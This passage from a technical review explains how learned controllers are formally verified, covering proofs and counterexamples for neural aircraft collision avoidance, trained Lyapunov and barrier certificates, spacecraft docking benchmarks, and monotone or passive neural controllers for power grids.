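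Teuber and colleagues then retrained the network, starting about 13 per cent of the training runs inside the regions that Mosaic had listed. After two rounds, the network was safe everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 on a scale that ran to 100. They suggest a backup controller that brakes in these states. Even in their simplest example, the proof still left a need for an override, but only in a small and precisely known set of states. Each check took between 47 seconds and five minutes. Tools that follow the network and the plant together did far worse on this problem.

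Their other example was an airship that had to avoid obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, the network flew a 30,000-step evaluation run without a crash, but the verifier found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. The gusts in training and evaluation were uniformly random, so the sequences that would have exposed the errors almost never occurred. The envelope has to hold against every sequence that the plant model allows, however unlikely.

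### Networks that keep aircraft apart

Most research on verifying learned controllers for aircraft has used ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that advise a pilot or steer a drone when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers compute the advice in advance for millions of situations and store it in a table that needs too much memory for certified avionics. A neural network can imitate the table in a fraction of the space. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) introduced a public system of this kind that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its nine small networks take up 103 kilobytes, compared with 1.22 gigabytes for the table, and match the table's advice 94.9 per cent of the time.

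The remaining 5 per cent might be harmless or fatal, and researchers at first could check only simple properties, such as whether the network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks, because they do not show that the aircraft stay apart over time. They used network verifiers to bound the advice for each small region of states, then computed where the aircraft could go. For their own systems, they proved that a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, was impossible as long as the aircraft's accelerations and turn rates stayed within set bounds.

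The networks for ACAS Xu, the version for drones, were harder to verify. The system has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, and switches between them depending on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), Clavière, Asselin and colleagues analysed the networks and aircraft together over up to 20 seconds of flight. They assumed that both aircraft flew at the same altitude and at fixed speeds, and that the other aircraft flew straight. After about 12 days of computation, they had proved the system safe from 90.3 per cent of the initial states. The method gave no answer for the rest because it overestimates where the aircraft can go. The unproved cases were most common when the other aircraft approached from the left or right.

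Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, covered the full range of speeds and angles by changing the system slightly. They rounded the state to a coarse grid before passing it to the networks, so the networks could receive only a finite number of inputs. Starting from every possible collision, they computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see which of these states would have produced the required advice. They repeated this until no states were left or the aircraft were too far apart for the system to be active.

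This search found collisions within a minute, and the original networks without rounding had them too. Bak and Tran had assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the drone obeyed the advice immediately and that the other aircraft only flew straight. In one case, the drone was already moving away from the path of a faster aircraft behind it, and the network turned it back into that path.

Random simulation alone would have made the system look much safer. Bak and Tran simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million and found about 17 collisions per batch when both aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 per batch when they were converging vertically. In 150 million of the converging encounters, no drone flying faster than 343 feet per second had a collision, but the backward search found a collision with the drone flying at 964 feet per second.

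The rounded system was proved safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, in a computation that took about 32 minutes on a large server. The proof checks for collisions only once per second and does not apply to the networks without rounding. But the method only has to run the networks, so it works for networks of any size and type with few inputs.

### Two proofs and six refutations

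Teuber and colleagues turned to vertical collision avoidance over unlimited time. They used an envelope that Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, Platzer and others had already proved in dL. The networks came from Julian's work but were larger than those of 2019, with 270 ReLUs in six layers of 45. Each network is used after one particular previous advisory and chooses the next from nine possibilities.

The study covers encounters in which the other aircraft flies level, is at most 8,000 feet above or below, and is 6 to 40 seconds from losing horizontal separation. Like the work on the envelope, it leaves out the advisory "clear of conflict". Under this advisory, pilots may fly as they like, so the proof does not rule out that the network gives it too early.

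| Previous advisory | Result | Run time | Regions with violations | First violation found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 hours | None | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 hours | None | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 hours | 49,428 | 2 minutes |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 hours | 34,658 | 5 minutes |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 hours | 5,360 | 58 minutes |
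| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 hours | 11,323 | 22 minutes |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 hours | 5,259 | 83 minutes |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 hours | 7,846 | 32 minutes |

The number of regions is a poor measure of danger, because each region is one linear piece of the network and may be tiny. An envelope can also be stricter than necessary, so a violation may not lead to a collision. Teuber and colleagues therefore give an example of a near mid-air collision for each of the six unsafe networks. In one example, the system tells the pilot to climb and then tells the pilot to descend, and the aircraft come too close six seconds after the second instruction.

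The proof for "do not climb" depended on Mosaic's exact check. The linear approximation alone reported violations that did not exist, so a tool without the exact check as a last step could not have proved the network safe.

The two successful proofs do not make the whole system safe. Once the "do not climb" network advises the pilot to descend, a network that Teuber and colleagues found unsafe makes the next decision. The proofs also assume that the other aircraft flies level. When the researchers let it climb or descend, a partial search found violations for "do not climb" and "do not descend" as well.

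### How far the method reaches

These networks, with 270 ReLUs, were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified. They compare this with about 100 ReLUs in other work on properties that must hold for all inputs, and about 30 in earlier proofs of safety for unlimited time. Some verifiers can handle networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but they check only tiny parts of the input space, such as small changes to a single image.

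A few hundred ReLUs are enough for a controller that takes a handful of numbers as input and replaces a table, but far too few for a network that steers by camera. A camera network's inputs would also be pixels, while the envelope is a rule about distances and speeds, so engineers would first need to prove a connection between the image and the state.

Teuber and colleagues see the main obstacle to further case studies as a shortage of networks that are actually safe for unlimited time, since no verifier can prove an unsafe network safe. Their own results fit this account: the airship network, six of the eight aircraft networks and the first version of the larger cruise control network all failed. In 2025, Platzer's group also applied dL to simulated highway driving and found that the specification did not match the simulator.

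The method also requires an envelope. For aircraft and cruise control, researchers could draw on years of work in control theory, and a tool called CESAR can now derive some envelopes automatically. Without such an analysis of the plant, there is no rule to check the network against.

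## Training a certificate with the controller and checking both by machine

The braking car has an envelope because we can calculate a stopping distance. For many plants we can't do the equivalent, and He, Shi and colleagues (2026) confirm in *State-Action Control Barrier Functions* that there is still no general design method. Chuchu Fan, Sicun Gao, Huan Zhang and their colleagues instead train a neural network to serve as the certificate, often together with the controller. A certificate is a function of the state, and if it satisfies certain inequalities throughout a region, the plant stays safe or settles down there.

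A trained certificate may be wrong, so a program checks its inequalities against the plant model. This check does not depend on how training found the certificate. As with an envelope, the check covers only a single step or instant, but its conclusion applies to unlimited time.

### The inequalities

Let g(x) be the state one time step after x when the learned controller chooses the input. A Lyapunov function V proves that the plant settles at a resting point x* if V(x*) = 0, V is positive everywhere else, and

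V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some constant κ between 0 and 1. V then shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step, which forces the state towards x*.

Trained networks rarely satisfy this everywhere, so researchers prove it for a region. Verification tools usually accept only boxes, in which each state variable has a lower and an upper limit, while the region in which a Lyapunov function works is normally curved. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, get around this by checking an either-or condition at every state x in a box:

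V(x) ≥ ρ, or else V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in the box.

If the condition is true, every trajectory that starts in the box with V below ρ stays there and converges to x*.

For example, suppose a plant has one state variable that follows g(x) = x³, with V = x² and a box from −2 to 2. V grows wherever |x| > 1, so a check that required V to decrease over the whole box would fail. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the either-or condition holds and certifies all starting states between about −0.95 and 0.95.

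For safety, the learned function is a barrier h. In continuous time, it has to satisfy

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

where f is the plant model, π is the controller and α is a positive constant. This is the condition that a barrier filter enforces at run time, but here the verifier checks in advance that the network meets it unaided. For a control barrier function, where one suitable input is enough, the verifier can test just the corners of the input limits if the input enters the dynamics linearly.

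The strict inequalities have no margin at the resting point, because V and its rate of change are both zero there. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, use a solver to check the region outside a small ball around this point and prove stability inside the ball from the linearised equations. Li and colleagues' continuous-time version also leaves out a small set around the resting point. They prove that every trajectory enters this set and stays in it, so a certified quadrotor would end up close to its hovering point but not necessarily at it.

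### Zero loss and the gaps between samples

Researchers train a certificate by sampling states and penalising the network wherever an inequality fails. A loss of zero means that no sample violates an inequality, but states between the samples may still violate one.

A bound on how fast the function changes can extend a check at sampled states to the states between them. Suppose the certificate requires F(x) ≥ 0, F is at least 0.01 at every sample, and F changes by at most 1 per unit of x. Samples 0.02 apart then prove the inequality, because no state is further than 0.01 from a sample. A range of 20 units takes 1,000 samples. With four state variables, the same range and spacing in each takes 10¹² samples. A trained network can also have slopes much steeper than 1, which would require even closer samples.

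He et al. instead build a margin into the barrier function. From every safe state, some input must take the plant inside the safe set by a fixed margin at the next step. A learned approximation of the function is then still valid if its error is small enough. But this result requires a bound on the error over the whole region, which samples alone cannot provide.

Some researchers train certificates on large amounts of data without a formal check, accepting some violations but expecting them to become rarer as the data grow. Fan has worked on such certificates for groups of robots, and Gao on "almost-barrier" functions for self-driving cars. Mandal, Amir and colleagues point out in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) that these methods cannot rigorously guarantee that the certificate is valid.

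### Propose, search, retrain

Counterexample-guided synthesis uses a verifier to find the states that sampling missed:

1. Train the controller and the certificate until no sampled state violates an inequality.
2. Ask a verifier to find a violation anywhere in the region.
3. If it finds one, add that state and some of its neighbours to the training data, and train again.
4. Stop when the verifier proves that there are no violations.

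In 2019, Gao's group used this loop in Neural Lyapunov Control, a method that trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together and used the dReal solver to search for violations. Mandal and colleagues add the neighbours in step 3 to correct the network over a small area instead of at a single point.

The guarantee comes entirely from the verifier's last search for violations, so unreliable training does not weaken it. But the loop may never reach a search that finds none, because each repair can create a violation somewhere else and the verifier can run out of time. Li and colleagues add that the loop usually needs a carefully chosen starting network and can produce networks that are hard to verify.

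### How α,β-CROWN bounds an expression

Zhang's group develops α,β-CROWN, a verifier that calculates guaranteed lower bounds for a function over a box. It first breaks the function into a computation graph, a chain of elementary steps such as multiplying, adding and applying a ReLU. Li and colleagues illustrate the graph with ReLU(2x − 1) + 3. A slightly harder expression shows the bounds at work:

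F(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − x + 0.6, for x from 0 to 1.

The aim is to prove that F is always positive. Its true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0.5, but the verifier does not have this information.

Over this box, y = 2x − 1 runs from −1 to 1, so the ReLU has a bend in the middle. The verifier replaces it with a straight line that never lies above it. Any line ay with a between 0 and 1 works. With a = 0, the bound is F(x) ≥ 0.6 − x, whose minimum is −0.4 at x = 1. The result is inconclusive, because F itself may still be positive.

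The verifier can now split the box at x = 0.5. In the left half, y is never positive, so the ReLU is exactly zero and F = 0.6 − x, which is at least 0.1. In the right half, the ReLU is exactly 2x − 1 and F = x − 0.4, which is also at least 0.1. This proves that F is positive on the whole box.

A simpler method tracks only the range of each term. In the right half, the ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and −x between −1 and −0.5, so the lowest possible sum is still −0.4. Unlike the linear bounds, this method does not account for both terms depending on the same x.

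The verifier can also adjust the slope. With a = 0.5, the bound is 0.1 for every x, and no split is needed. The α in the tool's name refers to optimising the slope this way. The β refers to splitting on whether a single ReLU is on or off, instead of cutting the box.

For a Lyapunov condition, the graph contains the controller, the plant model and the certificate. The verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each nonlinear step with a line, until it has a linear function of the state that bounds the output from below. It uses a line below the nonlinear function where the step's coefficient is positive and a line above it where the coefficient is negative. The minimum of the resulting linear function over a box is easy to find because it occurs at a corner. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

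Before this calculation, the tool searches for counterexamples by following the gradient downhill from many starting points. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

### Satisfiability solvers and mixed-integer programs

A satisfiability solver takes a formula describing a violation of the certificate's conditions and tries to prove that no state fits it. Solvers such as dReal can handle sines and the smooth activation functions of many networks by repeatedly narrowing intervals. They need a bounded region because, as Hu and colleagues note, no algorithm can decide such questions in general over an unbounded one.

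A mixed-integer program gives each ReLU a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. A solver then looks for the worst violation over all combinations. This method is exact, but it works only for networks and plant models made of linear pieces. As with Mosaic, the worst-case running time doubles with each ReLU.

Li and colleagues argue that both kinds of tool scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. This is the developers' own assessment, and their tutorial includes no timed comparison with the other solvers. Splitting boxes also makes their number grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as in a reachability grid. Halving every side of a box produces 16 smaller boxes when there are four state variables and 4,096 when there are twelve.

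The linear bounds can also be used in training, because they are differentiable with respect to the network's weights. In certified training, the loss is the amount by which the guaranteed lower bound on each box falls short of zero, so training raises the same bound that the verifier later checks. Boxes whose bound stays below zero are split further. For a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, Li and colleagues report that certified training produced a model five times faster to verify than one from the counterexample loop. They do not give the run times or the size of the region.

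### Docking a spacecraft

Mandal and colleagues tried the counterexample loop on a benchmark in which a 12-kilogram spacecraft must dock with another in two dimensions. The state has two position variables and two velocity variables, and the thrusters supply up to 1 newton in each direction. The speed limit is 0.2 m/s plus a small allowance that grows with distance, or about 0.22 m/s at 10 metres.

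Controllers trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to dock much more easily than to obey the speed limit. In 4,000 simulated runs per network, controllers with two layers of 8, 16 or 32 neurons always docked, but obeyed the limit in only 11, 30 and 5 per cent of runs, respectively. A controller with two layers of 64 neurons docked and obeyed the limit in every run, though 4,000 runs cannot rule out a true failure rate of up to about 0.07 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

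The researchers wanted to prove that the spacecraft always reaches a square 0.7 metres wide around the target without ever breaking the speed limit or straying more than a metre outside its starting area. Their certificate V has to satisfy three conditions:

- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is above 1 at every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal, wherever V is at most 1, it falls by at least 0.0000001 at each step.

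The spacecraft can never reach an unsafe state, because V would have to rise. V cannot fall forever because it has a lower bound, so the spacecraft must eventually enter the goal. But the guaranteed fall per step is so small that, under the proof, V could take ten million steps to drop by 1. Simulated dockings with networks of similar size took about 50 to 60 steps.

Without a certificate, a verifier would need one copy of the controller for each of those steps. The third condition contains the controller once and the certificate twice. The controller has two layers of 20 neurons and the certificate has two layers of 30, so the condition contains 160 ReLUs, which the solver Marabou could handle.

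Even so, the basic method succeeded in only one of 25 attempts, each limited to 12 hours. Mandal and colleagues then fixed the certificate's values inside the goal and the unsafe region by hand, which made the second condition true automatically. This worked for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target in each direction, but no further. For more distant starting positions, they built a chain of controllers, each steering the spacecraft into the area covered by the previous controller's certificate.

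| Starting positions | Certificates in the chain | Fastest total time | Mean total time | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within ±3 metres | 1 | 1.0 hours | 1.8 hours | 2 of 5 |
| Within ±5 metres | 2 | 1.8 hours | 3.0 hours | 5 of 5 |
| Within ±7 metres | 3 | 2.5 hours | 2.8 hours | 5 of 5 |
| Within ±9 metres | 4 | 3.6 hours | 4.4 hours | 5 of 5 |
| Within ±11 metres | 5 | 5.7 hours | 7.7 hours | 5 of 5 |

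These totals include only the fastest trial for each earlier link in the chain, so the actual computing time was longer than the table shows. Training always continued until the loss was zero, but the first networks to reach zero loss were usually not good enough, so the loop usually needed several rounds. The average ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 rounds, depending on the task, and the maximum was 10.

The result covers both safety and arrival over unlimited time, but only for a reduced version of the problem. The original benchmark starts the spacecraft up to 150 metres away and uses a controller with two layers of 256 neurons.

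### Why reachability analysis gave no guarantee

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes several other attempts on the same problem. Three used reachability analysis, which here means working out which states the plant can reach under one fixed network, whereas Hamilton–Jacobi reachability solves for the best possible commands.

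Exact sets of reachable states are too complicated to compute, so the program encloses them in simpler, larger sets. The researchers tried working forwards from the starting states but could not find a sequence of these sets that ended inside the goal. They also tried working backwards from the goal but had difficulty finding sets large enough to make progress.

They also divided positions within ±10 metres and speeds within ±1.6 m/s into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first could reach the second. If the arrows had formed no loops and never left the grid, the spacecraft would have been certain to reach the goal. But the researchers found loops, even with smaller cells, and every cell had a path out of the grid.

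Many of these paths were spurious. An arrow from A to B and another from B to C may involve different states in B, so that no real trajectory goes from A to C. In one example, the spacecraft moved towards the target for three steps, and then an arrow led to a cell in which it was moving away. The failure therefore came from the approximation and does not show that the controller was unsafe. A certificate avoids this problem because it requires V to fall from every individual state, without piecing paths together from cells.

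In another attempt, the researchers proved that within a few steps either the distance to the target or the speed always decreases. The proof covered positions within ±25 metres and took just over three minutes on average for each of 71 subregions. The spacecraft must therefore start moving towards the target at some point, but the proof does not show that it docks, because it could still stop short or turn away again.

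The original network with 256 neurons per layer failed this test in many regions. In one counterexample, it flew steadily away from the target for many steps before turning round. The researchers changed the reward to favour direct approaches and reduced each layer to 20 neurons, and the new network passed.

### Repairing a controller that fails

When verification fails, engineers can retrain the network. This worked for the cruise control that Teuber and colleagues verified, but retraining changes the controller everywhere and may cause new failures. Replacing only the last command before the violation is often too late. If the car in the braking example coasts at 20 m/s from 40 metres away, it hits the wall two seconds later. At ten decisions per second, the command that must change is 20 decisions before the collision.

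*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* presents ReachECO, a method that uses a failed reachability analysis to find where to repair a controller. It applies to controllers that divide the state space into cells and issue one fixed command per cell. ReachECO follows boxes of states forwards until one of them leads to a violation, then tries other commands in that box. If none helps, it goes back one step and looks for a command that is safe for one step longer, and so on.

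Repairs for different violations may require different commands in the same cell, so the program has to find an assignment that satisfies them all. It then changes the selected cells and leaves the rest of the controller unchanged. Such local changes are possible because the controllers in the study are Boolean circuits. In an ordinary network, changing one weight affects the output for many states.

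The procedure always terminates. If it returns a repaired controller, that controller is safe for a stated number of steps, or indefinitely if the set of reachable states has stopped growing. The procedure may instead return "unknown", because the boxes overestimate where the plant can go, as they did in the docking study. ReachECO repaired unsafe controllers for cruise control, two-dimensional docking and a car moving in two dimensions.

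### Reachability inside training and planning

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, try to prevent failed verification by computing reachable sets during training. Their program, DiffReach, encloses the reachable states in a simple set defined by a centre, a matrix that describes how the state depends on the initial uncertainty and on time, and a box that covers the remaining error. It bounds the neural networks with the same kind of linear bounds as α,β-CROWN and approximates known equations of motion with polynomials.

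Every step of this calculation is differentiable, so training can penalise a network when small uncertainties grow into large reachable sets, and a planner can adjust its commands to keep the sets small. Shen and Chou tested the planner on a simulated quadrotor and on a robot pushing a T-shaped object. They ran the pushing task both in simulation and on hardware.

The DiffReach paper reports experiments with up to 72 state variables. The matrix for a system of that size has only 72 × 73 = 5,256 entries, whereas a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. The 72 variables are not comparable with the docking certificate's four, because DiffReach starts from a box around one estimated state and covers a limited time ahead, while the docking proof covers a square of starting positions 22 metres wide and has no time limit. When the plant model is a neural network, the computed sets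 contain only the states that the network predicts, and the real plant can leave them if its behaviour differs from the predictions by more than the assumed uncertainty.

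## Giving the controller a form that is safe for any weights

Engineers have to check a trained certificate again whenever they retrain the controller, and the check can fail. Wenqi Cui and Baosen Zhang, who work on power grids, and Giancarlo Ferrari-Trecate and Luca Furieri, who work on general plants, avoid this by restricting the controller's form. They choose a class of networks and prove once, by hand, that every network in it keeps the plant stable. Training only picks networks from this class, so if it stops early or uses poor data, the controller may perform badly, but the plant still settles after a disturbance.

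### One generator and its energy

The alternating current in a power grid has a nominal frequency of 50 or 60 Hz. When consumers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Batteries and solar panels connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that can change their power output quickly. Engineers usually program inverters with linear droop control, which makes the change in power proportional to the frequency deviation. But an inverter can follow almost any other curve relating power to frequency, and reinforcement learning can search for a better one.

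Consider one generator connected to a large grid that runs at constant frequency. Let δ be the generator's angle relative to the grid and ω its frequency deviation. The plant model is

dδ/dt = ω and M dω/dt = p − Dω − u(ω) − B sin δ.

Here M is the generator's inertia, p the power that drives it, D its natural damping and B sin δ the power that flows to the grid. The controller's command u(ω) is the power that an inverter takes out when the generator runs too fast, or adds (as a negative u) when it runs too slowly. The generator has an energy

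E = ½Mω² − B cos δ − pδ.

Differentiating E gives Mω(dω/dt) + (B sin δ − p)ω. After inserting the model for M dω/dt, the terms with p and B cancel, which leaves

dE/dt = −Dω² − ωu(ω).

If u always has the same sign as ω, neither term can be positive, so E never rises. This guarantee does not require knowing the values of M, B or p. A network that breaks the sign rule can add energy to the oscillation. For example, if u = −2Dω, E grows at the rate Dω².

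With B = 1 and p = 0.5, the energy has a valley with its bottom at δ = 30 degrees and a ridge at 150 degrees, about 0.68 units higher. A generator in the valley with less energy than the ridge cannot cross it, and settles at 30 degrees because damping removes energy whenever ω is not zero. A generator with more energy may cross the ridge and lose synchrony with the grid.

### Why a network of generators needs a monotone controller

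In a network of generators, nothing holds the frequency fixed. After a power station fails, the generators settle at a common deviation ω*, where the controllers and the natural damping together make up for the lost power. The energy now has to be measured from this new resting point, and the controller at each bus (a node of the grid) contributes

−(ω − ω*)(u(ω) − u(ω*))

to its rate of change. Since ω* depends on a disturbance that nobody knows in advance, this term must be zero or negative for every possible ω*. That is true exactly if u never decreases as ω increases, which makes u a monotone function.

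The sign rule alone is not enough. Suppose u(0.1) = 2 and u(0.3) = 1, which both have the correct sign. If the grid is settling at ω* = 0.1 and one generator is at 0.3, the controller's term is −(0.3 − 0.1)(1 − 2) = 0.2, so the controller adds energy.

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) proves that monotone controllers make the resting point exponentially stable, so nearby deviations shrink at least as fast as a decaying exponential. Each controller needs only the frequency at its own bus. The proof requires the angles between connected buses to be below 90 degrees, which covers almost all practical situations. Cui and colleagues state that every starting state in this region converges, but the argument also requires a limit on the initial energy. As with the single generator, a generator that starts with too large a frequency deviation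 can swing out of the region.

### How to build a monotone network

Cui and colleagues use a network with one layer of ReLUs. For positive ω, the ReLUs switch on one after another as ω grows, so the output is piecewise linear. The slope of each piece is the sum of the weights of the ReLUs that are on. For the curve to be monotone, no slope can be negative, although individual weights can be negative.

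Training therefore adjusts the slopes instead of the weights. Suppose the slopes are 2, 0.5 and 3, with bends at ω = 0.1 and 0.3. The corresponding weights are 2, −1.5 and 2.5, and at ω = 0.4 the output is 0.8 − 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.6. One way to keep each slope non-negative is to train an unconstrained number and use its square as the slope. A second set of ReLUs covers negative ω in the same way, and the output at ω = 0 is always zero.

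With enough ReLUs, such a network can approximate any bounded monotone curve through the origin that has bounded slopes. Limiting the output to what the inverter can deliver flattens the curve at both ends but keeps it monotone, so the proof still holds for these controllers.

### Frequency control on the New England test grid

Cui and colleagues tested their controllers in simulation on a standard model of the New England grid with 39 buses and 10 generators. They trained the networks to minimize a combination of the largest frequency deviation at each bus and the average squared control power. The training used simulated runs of two seconds, based on the two equations per generator given above. Their proof does not cover the more detailed model they used for the tests, which included turbines and frequency measurement.

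Averaged over a range of starting frequencies, the monotone network's cost was 11.39 per cent lower than that of linear droop control with slopes optimised for the same cost function. When the load at one bus suddenly rose, both controllers allowed about the same maximum deviation, but the network used much less control power.

Cui and colleagues also trained a network without the monotone form. Its training cost converged too, with no sign of a problem in the training curve, but in the test it was unstable and caused large oscillations. They attribute this to the finite number of trajectories in training. The short runs may also have contributed, since a slow instability might barely affect the cost within two seconds. This single example shows that a good training cost does not guarantee stability, though it doesn't show how often unrestricted training fails.

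### Voltage control on a campus grid

Local grids also have to keep the voltage at every bus within about 5 per cent of its rated value. Inverters can raise or lower it with reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering net energy. Because these controllers act in steps, a monotone curve can be too steep to keep the voltage stable. In a one-bus model, a voltage deviation v becomes v − Xu(v) after one step, where u(v) is the controller's adjustment and X measures how strongly that adjustment affects the voltage. With X = 0.5 and u = 5v, the deviation grows because each step multiplies it by −1.5. The slope has to stay below 2/X, which is 4 here. Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, derived such slope limits for whole grids and built them into the neural network. Unlike the frequency result, this guarantee depends on numbers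 from the plant model.

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, relaxed the monotone condition for inverters that can exchange measurements. A single controller may violate it as long as the others compensate. For any two sets of voltages, the sum over all buses of the change in each controller's output times the change in voltage at its bus must be zero or negative.

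To guarantee this, they train a network g that is convex, or bowl-shaped, for any weights and use its negative gradient as the command. The slope of a convex function never decreases as its input increases, so the command never increases. The construction draws on *Structured Neural-PI Control with End-to-End Stability and Output Tracking Guarantees* (2023). The inverters also move only a fraction of the way towards the new command at each step, and the proof gives an upper limit for this fraction.

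The test system was a model of the campus grid at the University of California, San Diego, with 49 buses and 13 controllable solar generators. Yuan and colleagues trained the networks on 22 days of load and solar data from February 2020 to imitate optimal power flow, a central calculation that uses the state of the whole grid. They tested the networks on data from 29 February with 10 per cent random noise added. The objective to be minimised combines voltage deviations and power losses.

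| Controller | Voltage part of the cost | Total cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 2.061 | 2.376 | – |
| Each inverter sees only its own voltage | 0.615 | 0.772 | 67.5% |
| Inverters share data in five small groups | 0.600 | 0.758 | 68.1% |
| Inverters share data in two larger groups | 0.559 | 0.721 | 69.6% |
| All 13 inverters share data | 0.533 | 0.699 | 70.6% |
| Optimal power flow | 0.188 | 0.456 | 80.8% |

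Most of the improvement came without communication. With 1 per cent measurement noise, the largest error allowed in power systems, the cost rose by less than half a per cent. Yuan and colleagues did not include an unrestricted network or a linear controller in this test. They cite their earlier studies for the claim that learned voltage controllers can become unstable without the monotone condition.

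### Restoring the nominal frequency

Cui and colleagues' frequency controllers stop the frequency from drifting but leave it at ω*. Secondary control then returns it to 50 or 60 Hz. This requires a controller with memory, because the correction has to persist after the deviation is gone. The controller in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) has an internal variable s that accumulates over time, and its output is u = f(s), where f is again a monotone network through the origin.

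Yu, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation*, object that earlier work assumed monotonicity without explaining why it helps. They treat the grid and the controller together as a procedure that solves the optimisation problem of restoring the frequency at the lowest generation cost. Replacing u with f(s) is only a change of variables in this problem. If f is strictly increasing, each u corresponds to exactly one s, so the cheapest solution stays the same and the grid still converges to it. The shape of f affects only the path to that solution, which training is free to improve.

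In a test on the New England grid with a sudden disturbance at five buses, the frequency converged in 4.38 seconds with the learned controller and 7.07 seconds with a linear version of the same design. The learned controller also reduced the largest deviation from 0.1796 to 0.1680 and the control cost from 133.8 to 123.3. These figures come from a single scenario, and the proof uses a linearised grid model. The proof also requires a strictly increasing controller, so it does not cover one that is flat at its output limit.

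For small grids, *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) separates the network's activation functions from its weights, bounds each function between two straight lines and derives a stability condition on the weights. Training has to satisfy this condition as a constraint, whereas a monotone network satisfies its condition automatically.

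### Passivity

The generator argument is an example of passivity. A component with input u and output y is passive if it has a stored energy S, which is never negative, and

dS/dt ≤ u · y.

For a robot arm, u is the motor torque, y is the joint speed, and their product is the power supplied. The inequality means that the arm cannot store more energy than it receives, with the difference lost to friction.

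When a passive controller is connected to a passive plant, the controller receives the plant's output y and sends back −z, where z is the controller's output. The plant's energy rises by at most −z · y per second and the controller's by at most y · z. These limits sum to zero, so the total energy cannot rise. This argument requires the robot arm to be passive, but it does not use the values of the arm's mass or friction. *Passive iFIR filters for data-driven velocity control in robotics* (2026) notes that a passive controller can therefore ensure stability even when the robot model is inaccurate.

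A droop curve stores no energy, so it is passive if ω · u(ω) is never negative, which is the sign rule. The monotone condition, known in control theory as incremental passivity, applies the same inequality to the difference between two operating points. *Network-Independent Incremental Passivity Conditions for Grid-Forming Inverter Control* (Miller, Desai et al., 2025) proves this property for a particular inverter control scheme, with voltage and current as the input and output. Such inverters remain stable when connected through any network of passive components, such as transmission lines. Whether a device is passive depends on the choice of input and output. An ideal droop curve is passive between frequency and power, but ordinary droop control is not passive between voltage and current at low frequencies.

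Grid operators have begun to ask for passivity in grid-forming inverters, which maintain the grid's voltage and frequency themselves. According to *Passivity Shaping over Frequency Bands* (2026), a non-passive converter connecting an offshore installation triggered an instability in Germany in August 2024. Finland's grid operator, Fingrid, now requires grid-forming batteries to be passive from 0 to 47 Hz and from 53 to 250 Hz before they may connect.

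### Port-Hamiltonian controllers

A port-Hamiltonian model makes stored and dissipated energy visible in the equations:

dx/dt = (J − R)∇H(x) + Gu, with output y = Gᵀ∇H(x).

H is the stored energy. The matrix J satisfies Jᵀ = −J and moves energy between parts of the system without changing the total. The matrix R describes dissipation, and ∇Hᵀ R ∇H is never negative. Because the J term cancels, the energy changes at the rate

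dH/dt = −∇Hᵀ R ∇H + y · u,

so the system is passive whenever H has a lower bound. The single generator has this form, with x = (δ, Mω) and H = E.

A neural controller can have the same form. Training can choose any matrices A and L, and setting J = A − Aᵀ and R = LLᵀ gives J and R the required properties. H can be a network whose output is never negative. *Distributed neural network control with dependability guarantees* (Furieri, 2021) uses port-Hamiltonian controllers for networks of port-Hamiltonian plants. Stability does not depend on the weights or on which plants are connected, and in numerical tests the controllers performed as well as general neural networks. *Neural Distributed Controllers with Port-Hamiltonian Structures* (2024) guarantees that the controller amplifies the total energy of its input signal by at most a finite factor for any weights.

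*Co-Learning Port-Hamiltonian Systems and Optimal Energy-Shaping Control* (2026) learns a port-Hamiltonian plant model together with the controller. The controller adds artificial energy so that the total energy is lowest at the target, and artificial damping so that the plant settles there. The controller stays passive throughout training, which matters when a robot learns on real hardware.

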